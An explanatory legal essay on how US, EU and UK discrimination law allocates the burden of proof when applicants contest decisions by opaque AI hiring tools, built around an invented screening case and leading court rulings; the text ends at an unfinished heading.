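# The burden of proof when people contest decisions made by opaque AI systems

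## What is the burden of proof, and why does it matter for AI decisions?

The burden of proof is the legal rule that determines which side in a dispute must prove a contested fact, and so which side loses if the fact isn't proven. Courts need this rule because they cannot refuse to decide a case. In civil cases, which are lawsuits over rights and compensation, the burden normally falls on the person who brings the claim.

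Employers, lenders and public agencies now use AI systems to sort job applications, score borrowers and assess claims for benefits. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning the people affected cannot learn how they work. Someone who believes such a system discriminated against her has to prove something about software she cannot examine, and the organisation she is complaining about has the records that would help her. Discrimination law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom moves part of the burden of proof to that organisation in some circumstances. The outcome often depends on how much of the burden moves and what she must show first.

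### An invented case

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. 600 men and 400 women apply for a job with an employer that has bought a screening tool, a program that reads each application and either passes it to a recruiter or rejects it. The tool passes 180 of the men (30%) and 80 of the women (20%), and everyone else gets a refusal by email. The claimant, the affected person who contests the decision, is one of the 320 rejected women. She knows only her own result.

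The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions about people. It knows who applied, who passed and what the job requires, and if it recorded the applicants' sex, it can work out the two pass rates with a spreadsheet. But it may know little about how the tool reaches its results. The developer, the company that built and supplied the tool, has that knowledge. It has the model, the training data and the test results, but may know little about how any one customer uses the product.

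Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, list seven things that the parties to such disputes hold unequally: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. They add that a developer has stronger protection against orders to hand over evidence when it is not a party to the lawsuit, which is usually the case when the deployer bought the system. The developer may also have updated or withdrawn the model by the time anyone asks to see it.

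The claimant may not suspect that anything went wrong. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell point out in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that human prejudice tends to produce signals its victims can notice, whereas algorithmic systems produce no equivalent. Many people disadvantaged by an automated decision will never find out, so they will have no starting point for a claim.

### Two kinds of discrimination

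If the claimant does suspect discrimination, she could allege two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when an employer tells its recruiters to discard women's applications. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without justification. A tool that marks applicants down for gaps in their employment history might do this to women, even if it never receives data on anyone's sex.

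European and British lawyers distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination. The European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), which covers sex discrimination at work, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably on grounds of sex than another in a comparable situation. It defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that would put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. This exception is the defence of objective justification. The American counterpart is business necessity, which a claimant may answer by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

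Wachter and colleagues warn against treating the American and European terms as equivalent. They note that European courts have avoided strict statistical thresholds, preferring to judge case by case how large a disadvantage must be.

The evidence the claimant needs depends on whether she alleges disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment concerns the reason for her own rejection, while disparate impact concerns what happened to women as a group, so for that claim she needs figures about other people.

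### Production and persuasion

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean the duty to persuade the court, the duty to produce evidence, or both. O'Connor (2005), writing for the US Supreme Court in *Schaffer v. Weast*, quoted a textbook that calls the phrase one of the "slipperiest" legal terms, then used it only for the duty to persuade. The journal article *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* uses it only for the duty to produce evidence. The dictionary definition in the New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* covers both.

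The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for the court to consider it. A claimant who says a tool marks women down but offers no document, witness or figure in support fails at this step. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court on a point, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. When two experts disagree about the tool and the judge finds them equally credible, the claimant loses if she bears this burden and wins if the employer does.

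*Schaffer* shows how the burden of persuasion can decide a case. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, challenged the education plan that his school district had offered. The administrative judge thought the evidence was close, put the burden on the parents, and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the district should bear the burden, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise" (evenly balanced), and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the side seeking relief. It called decisions that place the whole burden of persuasion on the other side from the outset "extremely rare".

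The standard of proof in civil cases is the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. A fact is proved if it is more likely than not. A judge who thinks it somewhat more likely than not that a recruiter read the claimant's application will treat that as established. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a decision of the UK's then highest court, Lord Hoffmann compared this to a binary system with only the values 0 and 1. If the party with the burden of proof fails to prove a fact, the fact gets a 0 and the court proceeds as though it never happened.

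The burden of proof exists mainly for cases in which the evidence is too thin, unclear or unspecific to support a finding either way, the British judge Lord Leggatt (2023) argues in *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*. He doesn't think ties are the main reason for it, and he doubts that any judge can find two accounts exactly equal. O'Connor also said that ties are uncommon, in answer to the argument that putting the burden on schools would improve the education of disabled children.

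Leggatt illustrates this with an old puzzle in which a blue bus runs someone down, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses in town. About two thirds of the conference audience members who answered thought this was enough to prove the case. Leggatt disagrees because, although the figure makes it probable that the bus was the defendant's, it is not specific to this accident and too much other evidence is missing, such as routes and timetables.

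Leggatt thinks cases with such inadequate evidence are rare. That may be true of bus accidents, but it is a much less safe assumption for opaque AI systems, where one side holds nearly all the relevant information. In the litigation that Cen and colleagues reviewed, claims often stalled early because claimants could not make the preliminary showing required to obtain evidence.

### Presumptions and inferences

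Courts have some ways to deal with thin evidence. A prima facie case is evidence that would justify a finding for the claimant if the defendant gave no answer. For example, it might be enough to prove that an employer turned down a well-qualified woman and kept looking for someone with the same qualifications. Burden shifting is any rule that moves a burden to the defendant once the claimant has made a prima facie case.

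A rebuttable presumption is a fact that a court treats as true unless the other side produces enough evidence against it. For example, if a sender proves that she posted a correctly addressed letter, a court will usually presume that it arrived. What the other side must do to rebut a presumption depends on which burden the presumption shifts. Under the US federal rule, printed in Justia's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the opponent only has to produce evidence against the presumed fact, and the burden of persuasion stays where it was unless a statute provides otherwise. *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* in the Idaho Rules of Evidence states that if the opponent does not produce such evidence, the court must deem the fact proved. The EU directive goes further than either rule, requiring an employer facing a presumption of discrimination to prove that it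 did not discriminate.

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a court draws against a party that withholds or destroys evidence. If the employer deleted the tool's records after the claimant had asked for them, the court might conclude that the records would have helped her. Courts have wide discretion over whether to draw such an inference, so a claimant cannot count on it. The UK Supreme Court's *Royal Mail Group Ltd (Respondent) v Efobi (Appellant)* (2021) concerned a postman, born in Nigeria and qualified in computing, who alleged race discrimination after he applied for more than 30 managerial and technical jobs at Royal Mail and got none of them. Royal Mail called as witnesses two managers who knew in general terms how its recruitment worked, but none of the people who had rejected him.

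Mr Efobi wanted the employment tribunal to infer, from the recruiters' absence as witnesses, that they knew his race and that the successful candidates were of a different race. The tribunal declined, and the Supreme Court found no legal error in that. It held that tribunals should use common sense and consider such matters as whether the witness was available and what he or she could have said. The Court added that the two inferences would not have been enough to shift the burden anyway, so nobody had to explain any of the 30-odd refusals.

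### Three kinds of opacity

When an employer uses a screening tool, there may be no recruiter to question, and the claimant's ignorance can have several causes. *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, a 2016 article by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three. The first is secrecy, when a company deliberately hides how its system works to protect a trade secret or stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since most people could not understand the code and data even if they had both. The third is inscrutability. A machine-learning model can combine so many variables, in ways so unlike human reasoning, that its makers cannot explain why it produced a particular result.

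These kinds of opacity call for different remedies. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert can make up for missing technical knowledge if the claimant can pay for one. Nothing fully removes inscrutability, but anyone who knows how many men and women passed can compare the numbers without understanding the model. A general description of the tool is a poor substitute for access to it because, as Cen and colleagues explain, nearly identical procedures can yield different systems. A method may look harmless on paper even though the version that rejected the claimant is harmful.

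Opacity affects the employer too. If the developer keeps details of the system secret, the employer may be unable to explain its own decisions, and an employer without technical staff may not know what to ask.

### Ways to contest a decision

The claimant has roughly four ways to contest the refusal:

- She can ask the employer for its reasons. This costs little, but unless some law requires a proper answer she may get a single polite sentence.
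- She can ask for an internal review, in which someone at the employer looks at her application again.
- She can complain to a regulator or an equality body, which may be able to demand documents that she cannot.
- She can go to a court or an employment tribunal.

The steps often come in a set order. An American worker normally has to file a charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission before suing under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination. The EU directive requires member states to give claimants access to court, possibly after they have gone to another authority or through conciliation. It also requires states to let associations with a legitimate interest act for claimants who consent.

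Burden rules have the most force in court. The directive lets member states dispense with burden shifting where a court or authority investigates the facts itself, presumably because the investigator must then fill any gaps in the claimant's evidence. The rules also matter before a case reaches court, because an employer deciding whether to answer or settle a complaint will want to know who would win if neither side presented anything more.

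### Why the claimant loses if the employer stays silent

Suppose no rule shifts any burden, and the claimant must prove every part of her case. To establish disparate treatment, she must prove that she was rejected because of her sex. Her evidence is a refusal email, and 420 men received the same one. That email is equally consistent with a biased tool and a fair one. She has not met the burden of production, so the judge never has to decide whom to believe.

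Disparate impact is no easier to prove. She would have to show that the employer used a particular practice, that the practice disadvantaged women, and, if she bears the whole burden of proof, that it had no justification. She may not know that the employer used a tool. The employer has the pass counts, and any study of whether the tool's scores predict good work is with the employer or the developer, if anyone did one.

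An employer that does not bear the burden of proof can win even if it gives no reason for the rejection, or an unconvincing one. The leading British authority is a case about the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in calm weather in the Mediterranean. Her owners claimed on their insurance and blamed a collision with a submarine. The trial judge thought this extremely improbable, but he accepted it because the insurers' explanation seemed to him virtually impossible. The House of Lords reversed him because he could have found the owners' case not proved. In the passage reproduced by LAG, a British legal publisher, Lord Brandon said that the insurers were free to suggest another cause but that "there is no obligation on them to do so".

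She is also unlikely to get an adverse inference. Nobody has destroyed evidence, and Mr Efobi got no inference even though he could identify particular people who had not appeared as witnesses.

The rejected applicant might appeal to fairness. O'Connor took seriously the principle that a litigant should not have to establish facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary", and called it the parents' most plausible argument in *Schaffer*. O'Connor rejected it there because Congress had already dealt with the imbalance. Parents could see all the school's records on their child, obtain an independent evaluation at public expense if they disagreed with the school's own, and receive written reasons, including the options the school had considered and rejected. They could also recover their lawyers' fees if they won. The applicant has no comparable rights, so O'Connor's reason for accepting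 the default rule in *Schaffer* does not apply to her.

The judge dismisses her claim because she has not proved that the tool treated women unfairly, without finding that it treated them fairly. In Lord Hoffmann's terms, the discrimination gets a 0. The court never sees the figures of 180 out of 600 and 80 out of 400, although they are in the employer's database throughout.

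## How does US discrimination law shift the burden?

US discrimination law moves part of the burden of proof to the employer, but how much depends on the kind of claim. In a disparate treatment case, the employer only has to give a reason for its decision, and the claimant must still convince the court that the real reason was discrimination. In a disparate impact case, the claimant must prove that a practice disadvantages a protected group, and the employer must then convince the court that the practice is justified. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disputes the usual reading of the disparate impact rule in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). That opinion has changed how federal agencies behave, but it does not bind the courts.

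### Disparate treatment: the employer must give a reason

The rule for disparate treatment dates from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in a round of layoffs. He joined protests against the company, one of which blocked the roads to its plant. The next year the company advertised for mechanics and rejected his application.

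The Supreme Court held that a claimant like Green makes a prima facie case by proving four things: he belongs to a racial minority, he applied and was qualified for a job the employer was trying to fill, the employer rejected him, and it kept looking for people with his qualifications. These facts rule out the two most common innocent reasons for a rejection, that the applicant was unqualified or that there was no vacancy. The employer must then state a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason. The claimant can answer by proving that this reason is a pretext, or cover, for discrimination. McDonnell Douglas cited Green's protests, and the Court sent the case back so that he could try to show pretext, for example by proving that the company had kept white workers who had done similar things, but he lost.

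In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court held that only the burden of production shifts to the employer. An appeals court had required a Texas agency to prove that it had lawful reasons for passing over and then dismissing Joyce Burdine, and the Supreme Court rejected that requirement. The claimant's prima facie case creates a rebuttable presumption of discrimination, and an employer that stays silent loses. The employer can remove the presumption by producing evidence of a lawful reason, without having to persuade the court that it was the true reason. The claimant has the burden of persuasion throughout.

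A claimant can discredit all the reasons an employer gives and still fail to meet that burden. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge disbelieved an employer's reasons for dismissing a black supervisor, but thought personal dislike might explain the dismissal just as well as race. The Supreme Court held that the judge could infer discrimination from the false reasons but did not have to.

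The rejected applicant in the invented case could probably make a prima facie case if she was well qualified and the employer kept considering other applicants. The employer would then have to give a reason for rejecting her, which it would not have to do without burden shifting. It might call a manager to testify that the tool scored her below the cut-off and that recruiters saw only the applicants above it.

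It is arguable whether this is enough. *Burdine* requires a reason clear and specific enough to give the claimant a fair chance of rebutting it, and a low score shows how she was rejected but not why. A strict judge might ask what the tool marked her down for, and an employer that could not find out from the developer would be in difficulty. A more lenient judge would accept the score as the reason. She would then have to prove that the tool, or whoever set it up, rejected her because she was a woman, even though 420 men also fell below the cut-off.

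In 1991, Congress added another route to Title VII, under which a claimant wins if she demonstrates that sex was "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors played a part. The burden of persuasion then shifts to the employer on whether it would have made the same decision anyway. If the employer proves this, it avoids paying damages, though the court can still find that it broke the law. This route would help the applicant if she could show that the tool used sex or a stand-in for it, but she would need evidence from inside the system.

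### Doubts about the framework

The Supreme Court returned to the *McDonnell Douglas* framework in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that the department had passed her over for a promotion and demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. Some appeals courts, including hers, required claimants from majority groups to produce extra evidence at the prima facie stage. The Court unanimously rejected this requirement. As the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, it held that Title VII protects every individual equally, whatever their group.

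The Court only assumed that the framework applied, and Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote separately to question it. He objected that judges had invented it without a basis in the text of Title VII. He also thought it unsuitable for summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides whether a case needs a trial. At that stage, a claimant only has to show that a reasonable jury could find for her, but the framework can lead courts to demand that she prove each step. He added that the framework looks for a single true reason for a decision, although Title VII also covers decisions made from mixed motives.

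If the Court abandoned the framework, claimants could still win on the evidence as a whole, and most employers would still explain their decisions. But claimants would lose the presumption that gives them judgment when the employer says nothing. That presumption matters most to people with very little other evidence, which is often true of those rejected by opaque systems.

### Disparate impact: the employer must prove its justification

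The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. Both requirements excluded black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court held that this did not matter, because Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and "not simply the motivation". It put the burden on the employer to show that a requirement was related to the job.

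*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) reversed much of this. Nonwhite workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery held most of the low-paid cannery jobs, while white workers held most of the others. The Court held that these figures alone did not make a prima facie case and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. It also held that the employer had only a burden of production, meaning it had to offer evidence of a business justification, while the workers had to persuade the court that the justification was inadequate.

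In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress overrode the holding on the burden of persuasion but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice. The Act set out three steps in 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k). The key word is "demonstrates", which Title VII defines as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion.

1. The claimant demonstrates that the employer uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact. She has both burdens on this point.
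2. The employer demonstrates that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Both burdens are now on the employer, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the claimant wins.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by demonstrating that there is a less discriminatory alternative which the employer refuses to adopt. Both burdens are back on her.

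The employer can also challenge the claimant's proof of causation. If it demonstrates that the practice does not cause the disparity, it does not have to justify the practice.

In the invented case, the practice is the screening tool, and the evidence of its impact is that it passed 30% of the men and 20% of the women. Courts measure disparity in several ways, but suppose the judge accepts this one as large enough. The employer would then need to prove that the tool selects people who do the job well. If the employer had no study showing this, or if its expert and hers were equally convincing, she would win without having shown how the tool works. She would first have to get the two percentages, though, which is difficult.

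### When the parts of a decision cannot be separated

An employer could reply that "the tool" is too vague to count as a particular practice. The tool may use hundreds of variables, and the employer could insist that the applicant say which one disadvantages women. But the statute makes an exception if she demonstrates that the elements of the employer's decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis". The court may then analyse the whole process as one employment practice.

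The memorandum that Congress designated as the legislative history for this part of the Act gives the example of an employer that combines height and weight requirements to measure strength, from the 1977 case *Dothard v. Rawlinson*. Congress was not thinking of machine learning, but a model that combines many variables into a single score is similar. Suppose a tool rejects people who have both a gap in their employment history and a part-time last job. Removing either condition would change who is rejected, so there may be no correct way to say how much of the disparity each one causes. The problem is much worse in a model with hundreds of interacting variables.

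The claimant must show that the elements are inseparable, and her argument depends on why the model is opaque. A trade secret doesn't make a model's elements inseparable, because someone with access to the model could still study them. She has a better argument if the model is inscrutable, but she would probably need an expert with access to it to make that argument. The employer's expert could answer that a developer can remove one variable, run the applications again and compare the pass rates. The judge would then have to decide whether that counts as separating the elements when the variables interact.

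The applicant may not need the exception. The tool makes one decision, and the employer can count who passed it, so it is natural to call it one practice. In *Griggs*, the intelligence test was the practice, and nobody had to identify which questions were at fault. The exception is more important when several tools and people contribute to a decision and the employer has kept only the final result. If the employer in the invented case had recorded only whom it hired, the applicant could not easily separate the tool's effect from that of the recruiters who interviewed the people it passed.

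### Housing and age

Disparate impact claims under other statutes divide the burden differently. The Fair Housing Act does not contain the three steps, which came into housing law through the courts and a 2013 regulation of the Department of Housing and Urban Development. Under that regulation, the claimant had to prove that a practice had a discriminatory effect. The defendant then had to prove that the practice was necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate interest. If the defendant did, the claimant could still prove that another practice would serve that interest with less discriminatory effect. The department can change this division without Congress because it is set by regulation, and it did so in 2020 and again in 2023.

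The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims in housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas organisation alleged that a state agency had given too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly black neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. But the Court said defendants need leeway to explain the valid interests behind their policies, and a "robust causality requirement" should protect them from liability for disparities they did not create. The organisation later lost because it had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

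The Age Discrimination in Employment Act gives employers an easier defence, but they still have to prove it. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), a laboratory chose whom to lay off partly by having managers score employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills. Of the 31 people laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. The Court held that the employer has the burdens of production and persuasion on whether it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It does not have to show business necessity, and it can win even if a less discriminatory alternative existed.

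The 1991 Act did not amend the disparate impact rules for age, so claimants must still identify a specific practice, and they have no statutory exception when the elements of a decision process cannot be separated. Two federal appeals courts have also held that employees, but not job applicants, can bring disparate impact claims about age. These limits matter for AI because *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American lawsuit over hiring software, includes an age claim.

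| Type of claim | What the claimant must prove first | What moves to the defendant | What the claimant must prove after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (Title VII) | A prima facie case | Production only: a lawful reason | That discrimination was the real reason |
| Disparate impact (Title VII) | A particular practice causes a disparity | Production and persuasion: the practice is job related and necessary | A less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses |
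| Disparate impact (housing, 2013 regulation) | A practice has a discriminatory effect | Production and persuasion: the practice is necessary for a legitimate interest | A less discriminatory alternative |
| Disparate impact (age) | A specific practice causes a disparity | Production and persuasion: a reasonable factor other than age | Nothing |

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Executive Order 14281). In an internal memo, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) set itself a deadline of September 30, 2025 to close nearly every open charge based on disparate impact alone, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC also dropped its disparate impact lawsuits and cut funding to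 state agencies that brought similar claims, according to another law firm, Epstein Becker Green (2026). In June 2026 the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes disparate treatment. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic-appointed commissioner, objected that AI hiring tools can have "inherent biases".

The applicant can still sue. She must first file a charge with the EEOC, but Crowell & Moring expect the agency to immediately issue a letter that allows her to go to court. She loses an investigator with the power to demand the employer's records. She would have to find the pass rates herself, and pay for the lawyer and the expert.

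### The Justice Department's opinion

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the agency interpreted them. On June 9, 2026, the Office answered that they were not. It argued mainly that almost every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear liability will adjust their decisions by race to even out the results. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and in the Office's view it also forbids the government to pressure employers into doing so.

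The Office relied on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The city feared a disparate impact claim if it used the results, but the Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself discrimination. The Office adopted Justice Scalia's suggestion in that case that disparate impact might survive as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. It found further support in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), where the Court read the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

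To keep Title VII within the Constitution, the Office set three conditions:

- **Business necessity.** An employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Courts should presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are job related.
- **Causation.** The claimant must show, from her first court filing onwards, that the specific practice caused the disparity, and not outside factors or other practices of the employer.
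- **Alternatives.** The claimant must prove that an available alternative would cause less disparity and serve the employer equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, she loses.

The causation condition is fairly close to the statute, which requires the claimant to prove that a particular practice caused the disparity. The other two conditions would move much of the burden back to her. The statute requires the employer to prove that its practice is job-related, and a presumption in the employer's favour would leave it with little to prove. Under the statute, showing a less discriminatory alternative is a second way for the claimant to win, so an employer that cannot justify its practice loses even if nobody identifies an alternative. The Office, however, treats proof of an alternative as necessary for any liability.

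Under the opinion, the rejected applicant would probably lose. The employer could say that its tool helps recruiters by sorting 1,000 applications by predicted suitability. She would then have to prove that another tool would be as cheap and accurate and pass more women. She could hardly prove this without testing the employer's tool.

The Office also condemned the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. Under the guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure has a disparate impact generally has to validate it with evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. The Office counted between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending on the type of validation study, and considered this far more than Title VII demands.

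### Replies to the opinion

The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) argues that the opinion ignores Congress's 1991 decision to reject *Wards Cove* and return the burden of persuasion on business justification to employers. It also points out that *Inclusive Communities* was about housing and *Callais* was about voting. It answers the charge that disparate impact requires proportional results by noting that an employer with a disparity can keep its practice if it shows that the practice predicts job performance.

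The text of the 1991 Act supports the Center on the alternatives step. The U.S. Code ties that step to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. Yet the Office cites *Wards Cove* for the requirement that an alternative match the employer's practice in cost and effectiveness. The citation is partly defensible because the passage quotes a 1988 opinion, from before that date, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion.

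The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss. The Supreme Court warned in *Inclusive Communities* that liability based on statistics alone could push defendants towards racial quotas, and in *Ricci* it left open whether the Constitution limits disparate impact. The argument is weaker against the applicant's sex discrimination claim than against a race claim, because courts review government distinctions by sex less strictly. The Office still applied its conditions to all of Title VII, but it left out age on the ground that age distinctions do not raise the same constitutional problems.

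Some critics think the opinion concedes too much. Morenoff (2026), in a law journal article, calls its constitutional analysis admirable but faults the opinion for not reconciling its conclusions with the Title VII provision on which *Griggs* rested. The conservative Center for Equal Opportunity welcomed the opinion as clearing the way for "a true meritocracy", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

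### What the opinion binds

Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel bind the executive branch by long practice, but they don't bind courts and cannot change a statute. Private claimants can still bring disparate impact claims in federal court under the 1991 Act, and state agencies can bring them under state law. Epstein Becker Green reports that New York and New Jersey expanded their disparate impact rules in December 2025, and that Illinois and Maryland passed bills to write the doctrine into their statutes.

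Federal agencies have followed the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service, removed references to the 1978 guidelines from its hiring rules. On October 28, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on employers' use of criminal records. It has also asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

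Withdrawing the guidelines could also affect private lawsuits, because the guidelines are one reason employers record applicants' race and sex. The agency also plans to end larger employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their workforce. Economists who audit hiring practices told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits in recent years, although they still advised employers to collect the data in case someone sued. If the employer in the invented case stopped recording applicants' sex, nobody could easily work out the tool's pass rates for men and women, and the applicant would fail at the first step even though the law had not changed.

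No court had considered the opinion's reading of Title VII when Epstein Becker Green wrote about it in the summer of 2026, and none appears to have ruled on it by early December. The Supreme Court may reach the underlying question in a case about race in middle school admissions, which it agreed to hear in October (ABC News, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, 2026). The case is not about Title VII, but it concerns what disparate impact evidence can prove, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could affect employment law.

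## How do European and UK courts shift the burden?

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the burden of persuasion moves to the employer. Once a claimant proves facts from which a court could presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The rule covers direct and indirect discrimination. In American disparate treatment cases, an employer only has to produce evidence of a lawful reason.

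An American employer could answer the rejected applicant's claim by pointing to her low score, but a European one would have to prove that her sex had nothing to do with it. To benefit from this difference, she must first establish enough facts to raise the presumption of discrimination, and she has only a refusal email.

### An opaque pay system

The European rule comes from a case about pay that employees could not understand. The Danish manufacturer Danfoss added individual supplements to basic wages, based on criteria including mobility, training and seniority. A union acting for two women showed that men in their wage groups earned more on average. The lawyer Sand (2021), in *Proving discrimination*, puts the gap at 6.85% across 157 workers. The union argued that a woman at Danfoss could not identify why she earned less than a man doing the same work, according to ISAP's *Handels- og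 Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, a case summary from a Czech government database.

A Danish arbitration board asked the Court of Justice of the European Union who had the burden of proof in an equal pay dispute. The Court interprets EU law at the request of national courts, which then decide the case. In 1989, it held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that women earn less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Otherwise, women would have no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay. The Court noted that the employer would then have to explain how it applied its pay criteria, and so would be "forced to make his system of pay transparent".

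The Court was especially sceptical of ratings of work quality. Danfoss could justify the mobility supplement if it rewarded people for adapting to different hours and workplaces and Danfoss showed that this mattered for the job. But if the supplement rewarded good work and women systematically received less, Danfoss could not justify it, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. A claimant could make the same argument against an AI tool that consistently rates women's applications as lower in quality. The comparison is imperfect because the men and women at Danfoss did the same work, whereas male and female applicants may differ in their qualifications.

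### From *Danfoss* to the directives

The EU put the rule into legislation with the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 97/80/EC* (1997), which covered sex discrimination and repeated much of the reasoning in *Danfoss*. The UK was at first outside it, having stayed out of the agreement on social policy under which the other member states adopted it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 98/52/EC* (1998) extended it to the UK. Four directives now contain the rule:

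| Directive | Protected characteristics | Where it applies | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, social protection, education, goods and services, housing | Article 8 |
| 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work | Article 10 |
| 2004/113 | Sex | Goods and services | Article 9 |
| 2006/54 | Sex | Work | Article 19 |

The European Union's 2006 directive replaced the 1997 one, and the central wording is largely the same in all four directives. The claimant must establish "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred, and the respondent must then prove that it did not. The directives do not cover every kind of discrimination outside work. If a bank's AI scoring system refuses a loan, a borrower who suspects sex or race discrimination can rely on the EU rule, but one who suspects age discrimination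 depends on national law.

Directives set a minimum, and each member state has its own procedure for reaching it. Dawson's *Proving Discrimination* explains that states may adopt rules more favourable to claimants, but not less favourable. This leaves national courts much of the power to decide what is enough to shift the burden.

### What raises the presumption

At the first stage, a claimant has to show that discrimination was more than a possibility, but she does not have to prove it. Dawson gives the example of an applicant who can prove only that the successful candidate was a different age. This is not enough, because the applicant might have been less qualified or done worse at interview. If she could also show that she was better qualified and otherwise similar, a court might presume discrimination unless the employer explained its choice.

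It is unclear how strong the suspicion of discrimination must be before the burden shifts. Juliane Kokott, an advocate general (a member of the Court of Justice who advises its judges), argued in *Belov* (2012) that a claimant who had to prove discrimination with near certainty would gain nothing from burden shifting. The Court did not decide the point. Kogovšek Šalamon (2026), in *The Distribution of the Burden of Proof in EU Antidiscrimination Law*, knows of no later judgment that has settled it.

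Sometimes an employer supplies the evidence itself. In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian company said publicly that he would not hire immigrants to install its products because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court of Justice held that his statement was enough to raise a presumption of direct discrimination, even though nobody had identified a rejected applicant.

Most employers are more discreet, so courts must combine weaker evidence. The main example is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2015), usually known as *CHEZ* after the Bulgarian electricity company involved. In mostly Roma districts, CHEZ had mounted electricity meters on pylons at a height of six to seven metres, instead of the usual 1.7 metres. A shopkeeper in one of these districts, who was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter. The company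 said it was preventing tampering and illegal connections.

The Court of Justice left the decision to the Bulgarian court but listed facts that could support a presumption. The company had used the high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma. In other cases, it had blamed Roma people for most of the tampering. For nearly 25 years, it had treated every resident as a suspect, whether or not anyone had tampered with that person's meter. When the Bulgarian court asked for evidence of tampering, the company offered none and said the problem was common knowledge.

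An employer that called its screening tool objective and offered no evidence would be in a similar position to CHEZ. But CHEZ's failure to offer evidence was one item on the list. The first was a visible pattern in where the meters were, and the applicant has seen no such pattern in the tool's decisions.

### When the employer withholds information

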